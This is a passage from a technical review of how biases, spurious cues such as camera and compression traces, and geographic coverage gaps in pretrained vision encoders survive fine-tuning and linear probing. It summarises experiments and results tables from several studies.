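Another weakness of caption counts is that people leave out what they take for granted, which *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) calls reporting bias. For example, "yellow banana" is less likely to appear in captions than "green banana", because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Models can still learn "yellow" from other captions, since a colour looks similar on any object. They can't learn "before" this way, because a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* estimates that only 0.2%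 of the data could teach such relations in time, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. Searching captions for words can therefore underestimate how often something is pictured, and may not reveal that nobody describes it.

### Household photos from poorer countries

Counting how often captions name a concept also misses gaps within that concept. A caption with the word "soap" counts the same whether the photo shows a plastic bottle or a bar in a dish, so soap can have a high count even when photos of the kind found in poorer homes are almost absent.

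To find geographic blind spots, auditors need test photos whose origin is recorded. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* used Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items labelled by country and family income. The systems it tested in 2019 were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Besides looking different, some items appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, such as toothbrushes outside a bathroom.

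*No Filter* (2024) traced part of the gap to how many developers assemble a corpus, keeping only image-text pairs with English captions. Models pretrained on such a filtered corpus did worse on images from lower-income communities than models pretrained on captions from around the world, but better on ImageNet and other popular benchmarks with mostly Western images. A team that picks its base model by ImageNet score could therefore choose the one with the larger geographic gap. Pretraining on worldwide data first and then training on English pairs improved results on culturally diverse images without lowering the benchmark scores.

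These tests measure base models before adaptation. Only an adaptation experiment can show whether labelled photos from poorer homes close the gap, and other researchers have run one on Dollar Street.

### Cues that went with the label

A false association begins with things that occur together in the corpus more often than chance would have it. Auditors can measure this with *pointwise mutual information*, which for two concepts *a* and *b* is

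*PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]*.

Here *p(a)* is the share of captions that mention *a*, and *p(a, b)* is the share that mention both *a* and *b*. Suppose skis appear in one caption in 1,000 and people in one in ten. If the two were unrelated, one caption in 10,000 would mention both. If eight in 10,000 do, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is positive.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found a strong correlation between the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a pair of concepts in LAION-400M and the accuracy of CLIP models trained on that corpus. PMI adjusts for how common each concept is on its own, so this effect is separate from rarity. A model trained on many images of skis may still do worse when skis appear with things they rarely appear with in the training data.

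Encoders can pick up cues that are invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the features of 47 frozen encoders carry information about the camera and about later processing, such as JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. They compressed each ImageNet photo at one of six settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the features. Accuracy passed 80% with the best encoders pretrained on captions, compared with 17% for guessing, and was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders.

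For cameras, they gathered 356,459 Flickr photos with the camera settings stored in each file. Photographers use different equipment for birds and weddings, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. To prevent this, the researchers blacked out 95% of each picture, leaving only its margin. Every caption-trained encoder still identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, while random guessing among the nine makers would be right 11% of the time.

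Ramos and colleagues also tested whether this information interferes with recognition, since its presence in the features does no harm if nothing relies on it. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test photo according to the labelled photos with the most similar features. In one run, all the labelled photos of the correct class have the same compression as the test photo, and all the others have a different one. In a second run, the photos of the wrong classes share the test photo's compression. The pictures have the same contents in both runs.

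In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measure the influence of compression by the *distraction*, the classifier's accuracy when compression favours the correct class minus its accuracy when compression favours the wrong ones. If compression has no influence on which photos count as similar, the distraction is zero. If the two accuracies are 80% and 74%, the distraction is six points.

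The test for cameras is similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photo, the encoder has to find its partner in a collection. The search is harder when the non-matching photos come from the same type of camera as the given photo, because they share its camera traces. For that reason alone, one model fell from near-perfect results to below 85%. Caption-trained encoders had the largest drops and were also the most sensitive to compression.

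### Where the camera traces come from

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the traces to a spurious correlation in the pretraining data. If photos of one class tend to come from one kind of camera or have one level of compression, those faint signals help predict the label and are easier to learn than the shape of an animal.

They first measured how strongly compression is associated with class in ImageNet, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.047 for the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the version with about 21,000. Both are small, but networks pretrained on the second version were consistently more sensitive. Those networks also differed in other ways, such as training set size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

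The experiments that vary the association are more convincing. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's images with that setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a network from scratch on each version. As the share rose, compression became easier to predict from the network's features and the distraction increased. When the association was strong, accuracy fell on the ordinary test photos but rose on test photos recompressed in the same pattern. A model that relies on a false association should behave this way, because the cue helps only where the association holds.

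The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's maker, though the researchers had tampered only with compression. Training seems to have made them rely on faint pixel-level signals in general.

For captions, the researchers used about 40 million images from a version of LAION that still had their camera data, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings vary by topic. Football photos, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million images with a stronger, a natural and a weaker link between topic and camera settings (Cramér's V of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166), and trained CLIP-style models on each. With the stronger link, camera settings interfered more with the models and recognition was worse. The weaker link mostly reduced this interference and gave the best recognition, so the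 natural link in the corpus is strong enough to do some harm.

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds random colour changes, blur and greyscale to the pretraining images, as DINOv2's developers did, which destroys many of the faint signals. The other leaves the finished encoder alone and puts a small linear layer after it. A classifier tries to predict the compression setting from the layer's output, and the layer is then adjusted to make that prediction fail while keeping the features close to the originals. The two steps alternate ten times. The results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet were as follows, with accuracy in per cent and distraction in points:

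| Remedy | Accuracy | Distraction: compression | Distraction: resizing | Distraction: camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered images in pretraining | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Layer added afterwards | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The added layer was trained only on compression, but it also reduced the distraction from resizing and the camera. It lowered this network's accuracy by one point, while the accuracy of released models such as CLIP and SigLIP stayed the same or rose slightly. The layer also improved many results on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, though it sometimes made DINOv2 worse. The most sensitive encoders gained the most on these versions.

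A linear head on top of a linear layer still computes a weighted sum of the original features. A linear probe could therefore learn the same successful correction without the extra layer, if its new images included enough counterexamples, such as octopuses and fish photographed with the same cameras. If one diver took all the octopus photos with a phone and another took the fish photos with an older camera, the probe would probably use the camera's trace in the features to tell the animals apart.

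The distraction test deliberately creates the worst case, in which compression and class line up perfectly, and real collections are seldom so extreme. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much these traces affect downstream tasks. In their tests, networks more sensitive to the traces were also better at telling generated images from real photographs, so a team building such a detector would not want to remove the traces.

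### Reading a grid of colours

Lost detail is hard to audit with ordinary photographs, because a model can often guess the answer from the rest of the scene. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using square grids of coloured cells, each grid 512 pixels wide, and having the model report the colour of every cell as a number. Adding cells makes each one smaller, which increases the detail a model has to preserve.

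They tested the encoders from two families of multimodal models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They froze each encoder and trained a small convolutional network, a *spatial probe*, to read the grid from its features. The grid has three colours, so guessing gets 33% of the cells right. The encoders divide the picture into a 32-by-32 array of 16-pixel squares, so a 32-by-32 grid has one cell per square and a 64-by-64 grid has four.

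On dense grids, each encoder had regions where the probe did badly, and these regions stayed in the same places when the grid size changed. Two sizes of the SigLIP 2 encoder from Qwen3-VL, which share their design and pretraining data, had many of the same weak regions. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the weak regions to pretraining.

The probe also worked best on cells that lay wholly inside one of the encoder's squares and worst on cells that straddled a boundary. Whether an encoder preserves a small mark can therefore depend on where the mark falls in the picture.

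Developers of multimodal models usually continue to train the encoder together with the language model, on material that includes charts, tables and scanned documents. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoders before and after this further training. The cells below give the percentage of grid cells that the probe read correctly:

| Encoder | 32 × 32 grid | 48 × 48 grid | 64 × 64 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
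| SigLIP 2, as released | 75.4 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| The same, after training in Qwen3-VL | 100 | 72.3 | 54.8 |
| Small InternViT, as released | 100 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| The same, after training in InternVL3.5 | 100 | 98.8 | 69.3 |
| Large InternViT, as released | 100 | 100 | 68.0 |
| The same, after training in InternVL3.5 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 |

Further training helped every encoder, and some weak regions nearly disappeared. Many others remained, and several in Qwen3-VL were in about the same places as in the original SigLIP 2, based on a side-by-side comparison of error maps.

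This is the closest any of these audits comes to showing a gap that survives adaptation, but unlike in a typical adaptation, the encoder's weights changed, as they would in full fine-tuning, and the training set was far larger than a few hundred photos. Qwen3-VL's developers also changed how the encoder represents position, so the improvement can't be credited to the new images alone. The training images weren't chosen to repair these regions, so the result doesn't show that a targeted set would fail.

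### Missing from the features, or present and unused?

When a model gets a detail wrong, its encoder may have lost the detail, or a later part may have failed to use it. Which of these happened determines whether a team has to change the encoder or only needs a new head.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the two losses down separately for a multimodal model. Let *z\** be the ideal features for a task and *z̃* the best reconstruction of the image features after the model has translated them into the form its language model takes in. Then

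*‖z\* − z̃‖ ≤ ε_enc + ε_proj*.

The first term, *ε_enc*, is the distance between the ideal features and the ones the encoder produces. The second, *ε_proj*, is the information lost in the translation. Gao and colleagues argue that the second term can't be zero for tasks that are hard to put into words, such as judging whether two lines cross. They reason that if two images with different answers end up with the same reconstruction, the model must get at least one wrong. The inequality doesn't give the size of either term, so researchers have to measure both.

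In the grid test, when asked to write out a 12-by-12 grid, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights got 35% of the cells right, barely better than guessing. The spatial probe made no errors on a 32-by-32 grid using the frozen features of the same model's encoder. So for grids of that size, the detail was in the features, but the rest of the model didn't use it.

The translation step may not be the main cause of the errors. In the open models, accuracy generally fell from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write out the numbers, which suggests that they lose track of their position in the grid. Larger language models also gave better answers even with a worse encoder. The 32-billion-weight Qwen3-VL got 62% of the 12-by-12 grid right, far more than the 8-billion version, yet its encoder scored lower on dense grids than the one in the smallest models. A multimodal model's answers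 are therefore a poor way to rank encoders for linear probing.

If this small probe can read a detail, the features contain it, but if it can't, the detail may be either missing or present in a form the probe can't decode. The 55% on the 64-by-64 grid is therefore a lower limit on what Qwen3-VL's encoder preserves.

A successful spatial probe doesn't guarantee that an adapted classifier can use the same detail. The probe reads the features of all 1,024 squares, while many adapted classifiers, like the underwater one, use a single list of numbers for the whole picture. If that list is a plain average over the squares, swapping the contents of two squares leaves it unchanged, unless the features also encode position. The squares can therefore contain a detail that is missing from the head's input. In that case, a team can keep the frozen encoder and train a head that reads the squares individually.

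Such a head has more weights to fit, so it needs more new images, and 20 photos per class may be too few to recover a detail that only a complicated head can read. Even with a simple head, a small set can leave it unclear why a detail was missed. In the emerald study by Hackett and colleagues, the probe on DINOv3 features hardly reacted to flaws drawn into the photos, and there were too few stones to tell whether the features didn't capture the flaws or the probe hadn't learned to detect them.

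## Experiments that trace a bias or a gap into the adapted model

To find out whether a fault survives adaptation, researchers need two base models that differ only in that fault. They adapt both in the same way on the same new images and compare the results. With only one base model, they couldn't tell whether a bias came from pretraining or from the new images, which often contain the same false associations as the pretraining corpus.

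Most of these experiments come from two studies, both using small convolutional networks, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Salman and colleagues found that biases tend to remain after adaptation, even when the new images don't support them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the new images can correct much of the bias.

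### A yellow square in the dog photos

To plant a false association, Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of the photos in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the altered dataset and another on the original ImageNet for comparison. The idea comes from *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to training images and relabels them all as one chosen class. Keeping the true labels leaves ImageNet's other associations intact and resembles how false associations arise naturally, when a cue happens to appear with a correct label.

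They then adapted both networks to datasets of birds, cars, food and other subjects, which have between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. None of the new images contained the square. To measure what carried over, they used the *attack success rate*:

*success rate = P[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]*.

Here *C* is the adapted classifier, *x* is a test image with label *y*, and *T(x)* is the same image with the square added. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and misclassifies 200 of those 800 once the square is added, the success rate is 25%. A square can also cause errors by covering part of the object, so the evidence for inheritance is the difference between the two networks' success rates.

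When Salman and colleagues froze the encoder's weights and trained only a new head, the network that had seen squares in pretraining was more sensitive to them across the new datasets. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These results are averages over five runs.

The base model was more sensitive to the squares when more of the dog photos in pretraining had them. The adapted models inherited some sensitivity even when few pretraining images had squares, but their sensitivity showed no clear trend as the number grew. An auditor who finds that a base model relies only weakly on a cue therefore can't assume that an adapted model will rely on it weakly too.

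Most of these results come from ResNet-18, so they may overstate how much of the sensitivity remains after full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic test on several other standard architectures, adapting each to CIFAR-10. The sensitivity carried over in all of them when the encoder was frozen, but with full fine-tuning they all seemed more resistant to it than ResNet-18.

### Photos that contradict the cue

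None of those new images had a square, so they could not correct the network. In a linear model, adaptation cannot change the weights in directions that the new images don't span. Salman and colleagues therefore also tried adding the square to new images at random, in every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the inherited sensitivity, but training only the head left some of it.

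A head should be able to ignore a cue that predicts nothing, so this failure needs explaining. One possibility is that the encoder had merged the square with information the head needed, in which case no linear head could separate them. Another is that training a head favours whichever cues the encoder makes strong. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, work out how this happens in logistic regression with a small penalty on the size of the weights. Let *λ_k* be the variance of the features along direction *k*, and *v_k* the head's weight on that direction after rescaling all directions to equal variance. The penalty is then proportional to

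*Σ_k v_k² / λ_k*.

Suppose a false cue has a variance of 25 and the true cue a variance of 1. For the same effect on its output, the head needs only a twenty-fifth as much squared weight on the false cue as on the true one. A base model that reacts strongly to a cue therefore makes it easier for every head later trained on its features to rely on that cue. A few counterexamples may not change this, because a head with many features can fit them using incidental details and keep relying on the cue for everything else.

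*Whitening* rescales the features before the head is fitted, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which a false cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. Whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it still helped a great deal when there were more. It also made linear probes more robust on standard benchmarks for false associations. The method doesn't require knowing what the false cue is. But it only changes how the head weighs the features, so it can't separate a cue from information that the encoder has merged with it. It also needs an estimate of the variances, which is unreliable with 768 features and 100 photos, and Holstege and colleagues use a statistical correction for this.

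Balanced new images also have limits with self-supervised encoders. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pretrained ResNets without labels on five datasets with false associations, such as one where the background correlates with the species of bird. They then froze the encoders and trained linear heads on balanced images. Balancing the pretraining images as well did not reliably produce better features. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the cropping and colour changes that such pretraining relies on. A crop can lose the bird and keep the water behind it, so the encoder learns to treat different birds on the same background as similar. In the four datasets where they measured this, these changes were more likely to blur the difference between two classes on the same background than between two backgrounds with the same class.

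Counterexamples reduce a model's reliance on a misleading cue more than an equal number of ordinary images. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a network trained on CIFAR-10 had come to rely on a planted patch, apparently as a sign of cars. Adding the patch to 9,000 test photos of other things changed its answer for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean images. Updating the network with 50 counterexamples cut this to about 10%, while 50 comparable images without the patch cut it only to about 25%. Accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5% with the counterexamples. The counterexamples worked better in all five runs, but the patch still changed the updated network's answers about eight times as often as the clean network's. The network was also repaired on its original task, which may be easier than removing a cue while learning a new task.

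### Cues from ordinary photographs

Salman and colleagues also built biased base models from unaltered photos. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, chosen so that the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They trained a comparison network on photos without people. They then adapted both to 485 cats and 485 dogs photographed without people. The biased network remained highly sensitive to people in the picture, whether they trained only its head or all of it during adaptation. The comparison network also reacted slightly to people, perhaps because of other objects in the same photos.

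Another experiment used CelebA, a collection of face photos, and the task of sorting young faces from old ones. In the biased pretraining set, 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women's and 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men's. In the comparison set, both ages were half women. Salman and colleagues then adapted the networks to 10,000 different faces, using three mixes of men and women. One had only women, one had 20% men and one had 50%, and each gender was half young and half old. In every mix, the network with the biased pretraining ended up more sensitive to gender than the comparison network, with both kinds of adaptation. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which mix one of the charts shows, but the appendix covers all three.)

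Unlike the yellow-square bias, this bias remained after full fine-tuning on balanced images, which makes the result harder to explain. One likely reason is that the base model had already learned the same task. If it already classified most of the new faces correctly, few errors were left to change its weights. Gender also affects the whole face, including features that change with age, so it is harder to separate from signs of age than a yellow square is from the dog in a photo.

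The third experiment used biases already present in ImageNet. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and an ordinary network trained on it tends to answer "tennis ball" when a round yellow shape is pasted onto a picture. Salman and colleagues adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and no tennis balls. When they pasted the yellow shape onto the test images, the adapted network's answers shifted heavily towards some classes, both with a frozen encoder and with full fine-tuning. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch spread its answers almost evenly. They saw the same pattern with a chain-link fence and a hat, and with other datasets, including ones of birds, aircraft and scenes.

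Even full fine-tuning on 50,000 images did not remove the reaction to yellow circles, presumably because few of those images contradicted it. The mistake changed form, because a CIFAR-10 model can't answer "tennis ball" and has to pick one of its ten classes. A team that checked the adapted model only for its base model's known mistakes would miss this one. But Salman and colleagues pasted the shapes onto the images, so the tests don't measure how often such a bias causes errors on ordinary photos.

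### How many new images it takes to dilute a bias

Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer in all their experiments, using ResNet-50 networks. In their test of false associations, they first trained a base model on CelebA to do nothing but tell men from women. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They fine-tuned each base model to detect 11 other attributes, such as earrings, and measured the bias as a difference in false positive rates:

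*bias = FPR(women) − FPR(men)*.

The false positive rate (FPR) for eyebags among women is the share of women without eyebags whom the model labels as having them. A bias of −0.46 means the rate is 46 percentage points lower for women than for men.

With 1,024 new images, the gender-trained base model led to more bias than any of the comparison models for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags) and made no difference for the other seven. This is a mild result, given that the base model had learned only gender.

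The adapted models inherited more bias when the attribute was more strongly associated with gender in the new images and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. To measure which was easier to see, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on faces in which gender and the attribute always matched, then tested which of the two it had learned. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because they come from only 11 attributes, each at two strengths of association.

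The number of new images also affected bias. Wang and Russakovsky varied it from 16 to 8,192 and then used all 130,000. For earrings, the model pretrained on gender was no more biased than a comparison model after about 512 new images. For eyebags, which are harder to see and more closely correlated with gender, this took about 4,096 images. Networks trained from scratch were less biased than either model, but much less accurate when images were scarce.

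But more images don't always help. Wang and Russakovsky also selected the half of COCO in which objects best predicted the gender of the people in the picture. When they raised the number of new images from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap between the gender-trained base model and the comparison model grew. They suspect that the association was so strong in these images that keeping it helped the network. Extra images therefore weaken an inherited association only if enough of them contradict it.

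Pretraining also matters when the new images have a bias of their own. *From Fake to Real* (2023) pretrained networks on computer-generated faces and then fine-tuned them on skewed sets of real ones. Networks pretrained on balanced synthetic faces scored 82.3 and 88.6 on the paper's two measures, compared with 69.6 and 84.4 for networks pretrained on synthetic faces with the same skew as the real ones.

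### Changing the mix

Collecting thousands more photos is expensive, so Wang and Russakovsky tried changing the mix of the new images while keeping their number at 1,024. They started from several widely used base models, including MoCo, a self-supervised one. They built a task in which only 20% of the people with eyebags were women, although half of all the people were. They then raised that share in the new images and left it at 20% in the test images. They changed the mix either by collecting different photos or by giving the existing photos different weights during training. The results for MoCo were:

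| Women among people with eyebags | Different photos: AUC | Different photos: bias | Reweighted photos: AUC | Reweighted photos: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Going from 20% to 30% cut the bias by about two-fifths without lowering AUC, and going to 40% nearly eliminated it but lowered AUC by three points. Reweighting needs no new photos but was less effective. With only 128 new images, the mix had to change more to reduce the bias.

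The results were noisier on COCO, where there were 5,000 new images and the biases were small. The most accurate base model for detecting chairs was pretrained on photos of places and had an AUC of 0.84 and a bias of −0.024. Raising the share of women among people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% left the AUC at 0.84 and cut the bias to −0.002.

These experiments show how to make an adapted model less biased, but they are weaker evidence about whether the bias is inherited from the base model. The new images were heavily skewed, so a network would have learned some bias from them whatever its base model. The drop from −0.46 to −0.27 is in total bias, and the experiments can't separate out the part that came from MoCo's pretraining.

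### Kinds of image the base model never saw

Gaps in coverage need a different test, because the base model has nothing to unlearn. Wang and Russakovsky treated pairs of face attributes as subtypes of one class, such as blond and brown hair as subtypes of "light hair". They trained one base model to recognise only the first subtype and another only the second, then fine-tuned both to detect the whole class. They measured the effect of the gap as the difference between the two models' AUCs on the second subtype.

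With 128 new images and the two subtypes equally common, the gap lowered AUC by an average of 0.124 across 12 pairs. With 1,024 images, the drop was 0.036, about 70% smaller but still statistically significant.

In a more realistic version, only 10% of the positive examples were of the subtype that the base model had never seen. When that share was raised to 30%, the model did as well on this subtype as a model pretrained on it in six of the 12 pairs with 128 new images, and in eight of the 12 with 1,024.

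They also tested geographic gaps on Dollar Street, the collection of household photos from around the world. The task was to recognise 15 kinds of object, and the 128 new images were mostly from COCO, whose photos come largely from richer places. One base model was pretrained on ImageNet and the other on GeoDE, a collection that its makers had gathered to be geographically diverse. An answer counted as correct if the right object was among the model's top five. The accuracies were:

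| Base model | New images from Dollar Street | Accuracy on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% | 8.4% |
| GeoDE | 10% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 21.7% |

The extra 10% is about 13 photos, fewer than one for each kind of object. With them, the ImageNet model did much better than the GeoDE model, which had more diverse pretraining. But the GeoDE model didn't get those photos and might have gained as much from them, so the comparison doesn't show that diverse pretraining is pointless.

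All three scores are also very low. With only 15 possible answers, five random guesses would be right a third of the time, so the models presumably chose from a longer list. If that list was COCO's 80 objects, five random guesses would be right about 6% of the time, barely below the first result. The experiment supports choosing new images to fill a known gap, but a model that is wrong on four out of five photos still has that gap.

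### Measuring released models before and after

Most of these experiments use base models that were built to have a fault. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, instead measured gender associations in six released models. They collected small sets of photos showing objects alone, with a man, and with a woman, then computed how similar the features of these sets were, for example by comparing photos of a car with photos of a car and a man. They then fully fine-tuned each model on COCO or the much larger Open Images collection and measured the similarities again.

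Their *bias transfer score* is the rank correlation between the similarities before and after. A score of 1 means that the pairs kept the same order, and a score near 0 means that the old order says nothing about the new one. The scores for pairs of objects and people were:

| Base model | Pretraining | After COCO | After Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
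| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT (ResNet-50) | larger ImageNet, labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | ImageNet, no labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo (ResNet-50) | ImageNet, no labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Five of the six scores are lower after fine-tuning on the larger collection, in line with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that fine-tuning on more images weakens the effects of pretraining. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models pretrained with supervision on large datasets retain their biases most. The table supports this only loosely, because SimCLR and MoCo have very different scores even though both are self-supervised and were pretrained on the same images, and SimCLR's score is close to that of the supervised ResNet-50. The reported p-values correspond to only 9 pairs for COCO and 12 for Open Images, so the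 individual scores are rough.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean an inherited bias either. A car with a man in front of it may resemble a car alone because of how such photos look, both before and after fine-tuning. A second test by Ranjit and colleagues measured how strongly models associated men with cars and women with fashion items. CLIP already made this association, and fine-tuning on Open Images weakened it from 0.96 to 0.76. In BiT, it grew from 0.52 to 1.00. SimCLR and the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels had no significant association before fine-tuning but had one afterward, so the new images can supply a stereotype that the base model lacked.

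Pretraining can also teach a model to rely on position, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, estimated what share of a model's answer depends on where things are in the picture rather than what they look like. The share was about 0.2 for a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on five datasets, including satellite photos and house numbers, and trained the same network from scratch on each. The fine-tuned versions depended on position slightly less than those trained from scratch.

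Networks without pretraining end up with at least as much position bias as pretrained ones, so the new images could account for all of it, though Bruintjes and van Gemert think that pretraining passes some on. The differences are small, and the researchers trained each network only once. Position is also sometimes a valid cue. In the house-number dataset, the task is to read the middle digit, so a network that ignored position would fail.

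In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) studied three families of models that combine images and text. They found that how much a model amplified gender bias in pretraining was independent of how much it did so after fine-tuning. Yet when they continued the pretraining on gender-neutral data, the differences between groups in the fine-tuned models shrank, with little loss of performance. A weak correlation across models therefore doesn't prove that changing a particular model's pretraining has no effect on its bias after fine-tuning.

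### Why the two main studies reach different conclusions

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. This explains the yellow squares, where balanced images removed the inherited sensitivity only when the whole network was free to change. It doesn't explain the people, faces and tennis balls, where the bias persisted under full fine-tuning too. Comparing the experiments by what the new images contained accounts for more of the difference:

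| Experiment | Layers trained | New images | Counterexamples? | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Head | Thousands | None | Clear |
| Yellow square | All | Thousands | None | Weaker |
| Yellow square, balanced | Head | Thousands | Many | Reduced |
| Yellow square, balanced | All | Thousands | Many | Removed |
| Dogs with people | Head or all | 970 | None | Clear |
| Tennis ball, CIFAR-10 | Head or all | 50,000 | Few or none | Clear |
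| Age and gender, half men | Head or all | 10,000 | Many | Some left |
| Face attributes | All | 1,024 | Some | 4 of 11 attributes |
| Eyebags | All | About 4,096 | Some | None detectable |

In most of Wang and Russakovsky's experiments on faces, the new images included men and women with and without the attribute, so some images contradicted the gender cue. In the most extreme mixes, everyone with the attribute was of the same gender. Salman and colleagues mostly studied cases where no new images contradicted the bias. Without such counterexamples, a bias remained even after full fine-tuning on 50,000 images, but when counterexamples were included, a few hundred to a few thousand images were usually enough to correct it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a robust hair-colour classifier from as few as 64 well-chosen photos.

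The age-and-gender experiment is the exception, because some inherited bias remained despite counterexamples, 10,000 images and full fine-tuning. Among the experiments in the table that had counterexamples, it was also the only one whose base model had already learned the new task. Salman and colleagues compared sensitivity to a cue, while Wang and Russakovsky compared error rates between groups. A small leftover sensitivity may not show up as a difference in error rates.

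Choosing which layers to train is an imprecise way to remove a cue. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that when networks learn a planted cue, no single layer holds it. Unfreezing one or two layers may therefore leave much of an inherited association in the others. The paper also found that an encoder trained on clean images makes the last layers rely on the true features, which fits the results for linear probes.

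### Larger and newer base models

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are far smaller than current encoders, and nobody seems to have repeated the yellow-square experiment on DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, describes research on bias transfer as mostly about language models, with Salman and colleagues as the exception in vision. Several studies of larger models do test parts of the question.

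The closest experiment is in *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), which took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias and turned each into a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. The study froze both the CLIP encoder and a language model and trained only a small two-layer network to connect them. All ten used the same training images, starting with 558,000 captioned pictures. If bias carried over, the most biased encoders should have produced the most biased final models. Across 28 combinations of bias measures and groups, the strongest rank correlation between encoder bias and final model bias was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

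Ramos and colleagues think the frozen language model explains this, because the connector has to translate every encoder's features into the same form. They measured how similarly the ten models arrange a set of photos, and average agreement rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it. Models with such similar features should also have very similar biases.

This is weaker evidence against inheritance than it looks. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. A rank correlation can't detect a bias that all ten encoders share, and CLIP models trained on similar web captions probably share many. The bias ranking also depends on the test photos. Before adaptation, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole photo collection had the highest bias on that collection's guitar pictures.

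LoRA doesn't appear to leave larger gaps between groups than full fine-tuning does. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared the two on transformers, including ViT-Base and the larger Swin-v2-Large. The worst-off group generally did about equally well with either method. On ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate for Black people when estimating age from faces, but this difference disappeared on Swin-v2-Large. The study didn't include a base model without the bias for comparison, so it can't show whether the two methods inherit the same amount of bias.

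Fine-tuning can also strengthen a false association. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) measured gaps between age groups and between men and women before and after full fine-tuning. The gaps generally shrank for GLoRIA and grew for the other models.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) fine-tuned part of one medical base model on two collections of eye photographs and found a similar contrast. On PAPILA, a small collection in which disease is closely tied to age, the AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the link between the model's scores and age in healthy eyes nearly doubled, and the drop in performance after matching patients by age more than doubled. Tracking only the AUC would have missed both changes. On the larger ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the gain held when patients were matched by age. The collections differ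 in both size and how closely disease is tied to age, so either could explain the contrast.

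## Tests under changed conditions: what fine-tuning keeps, loses and cannot repair

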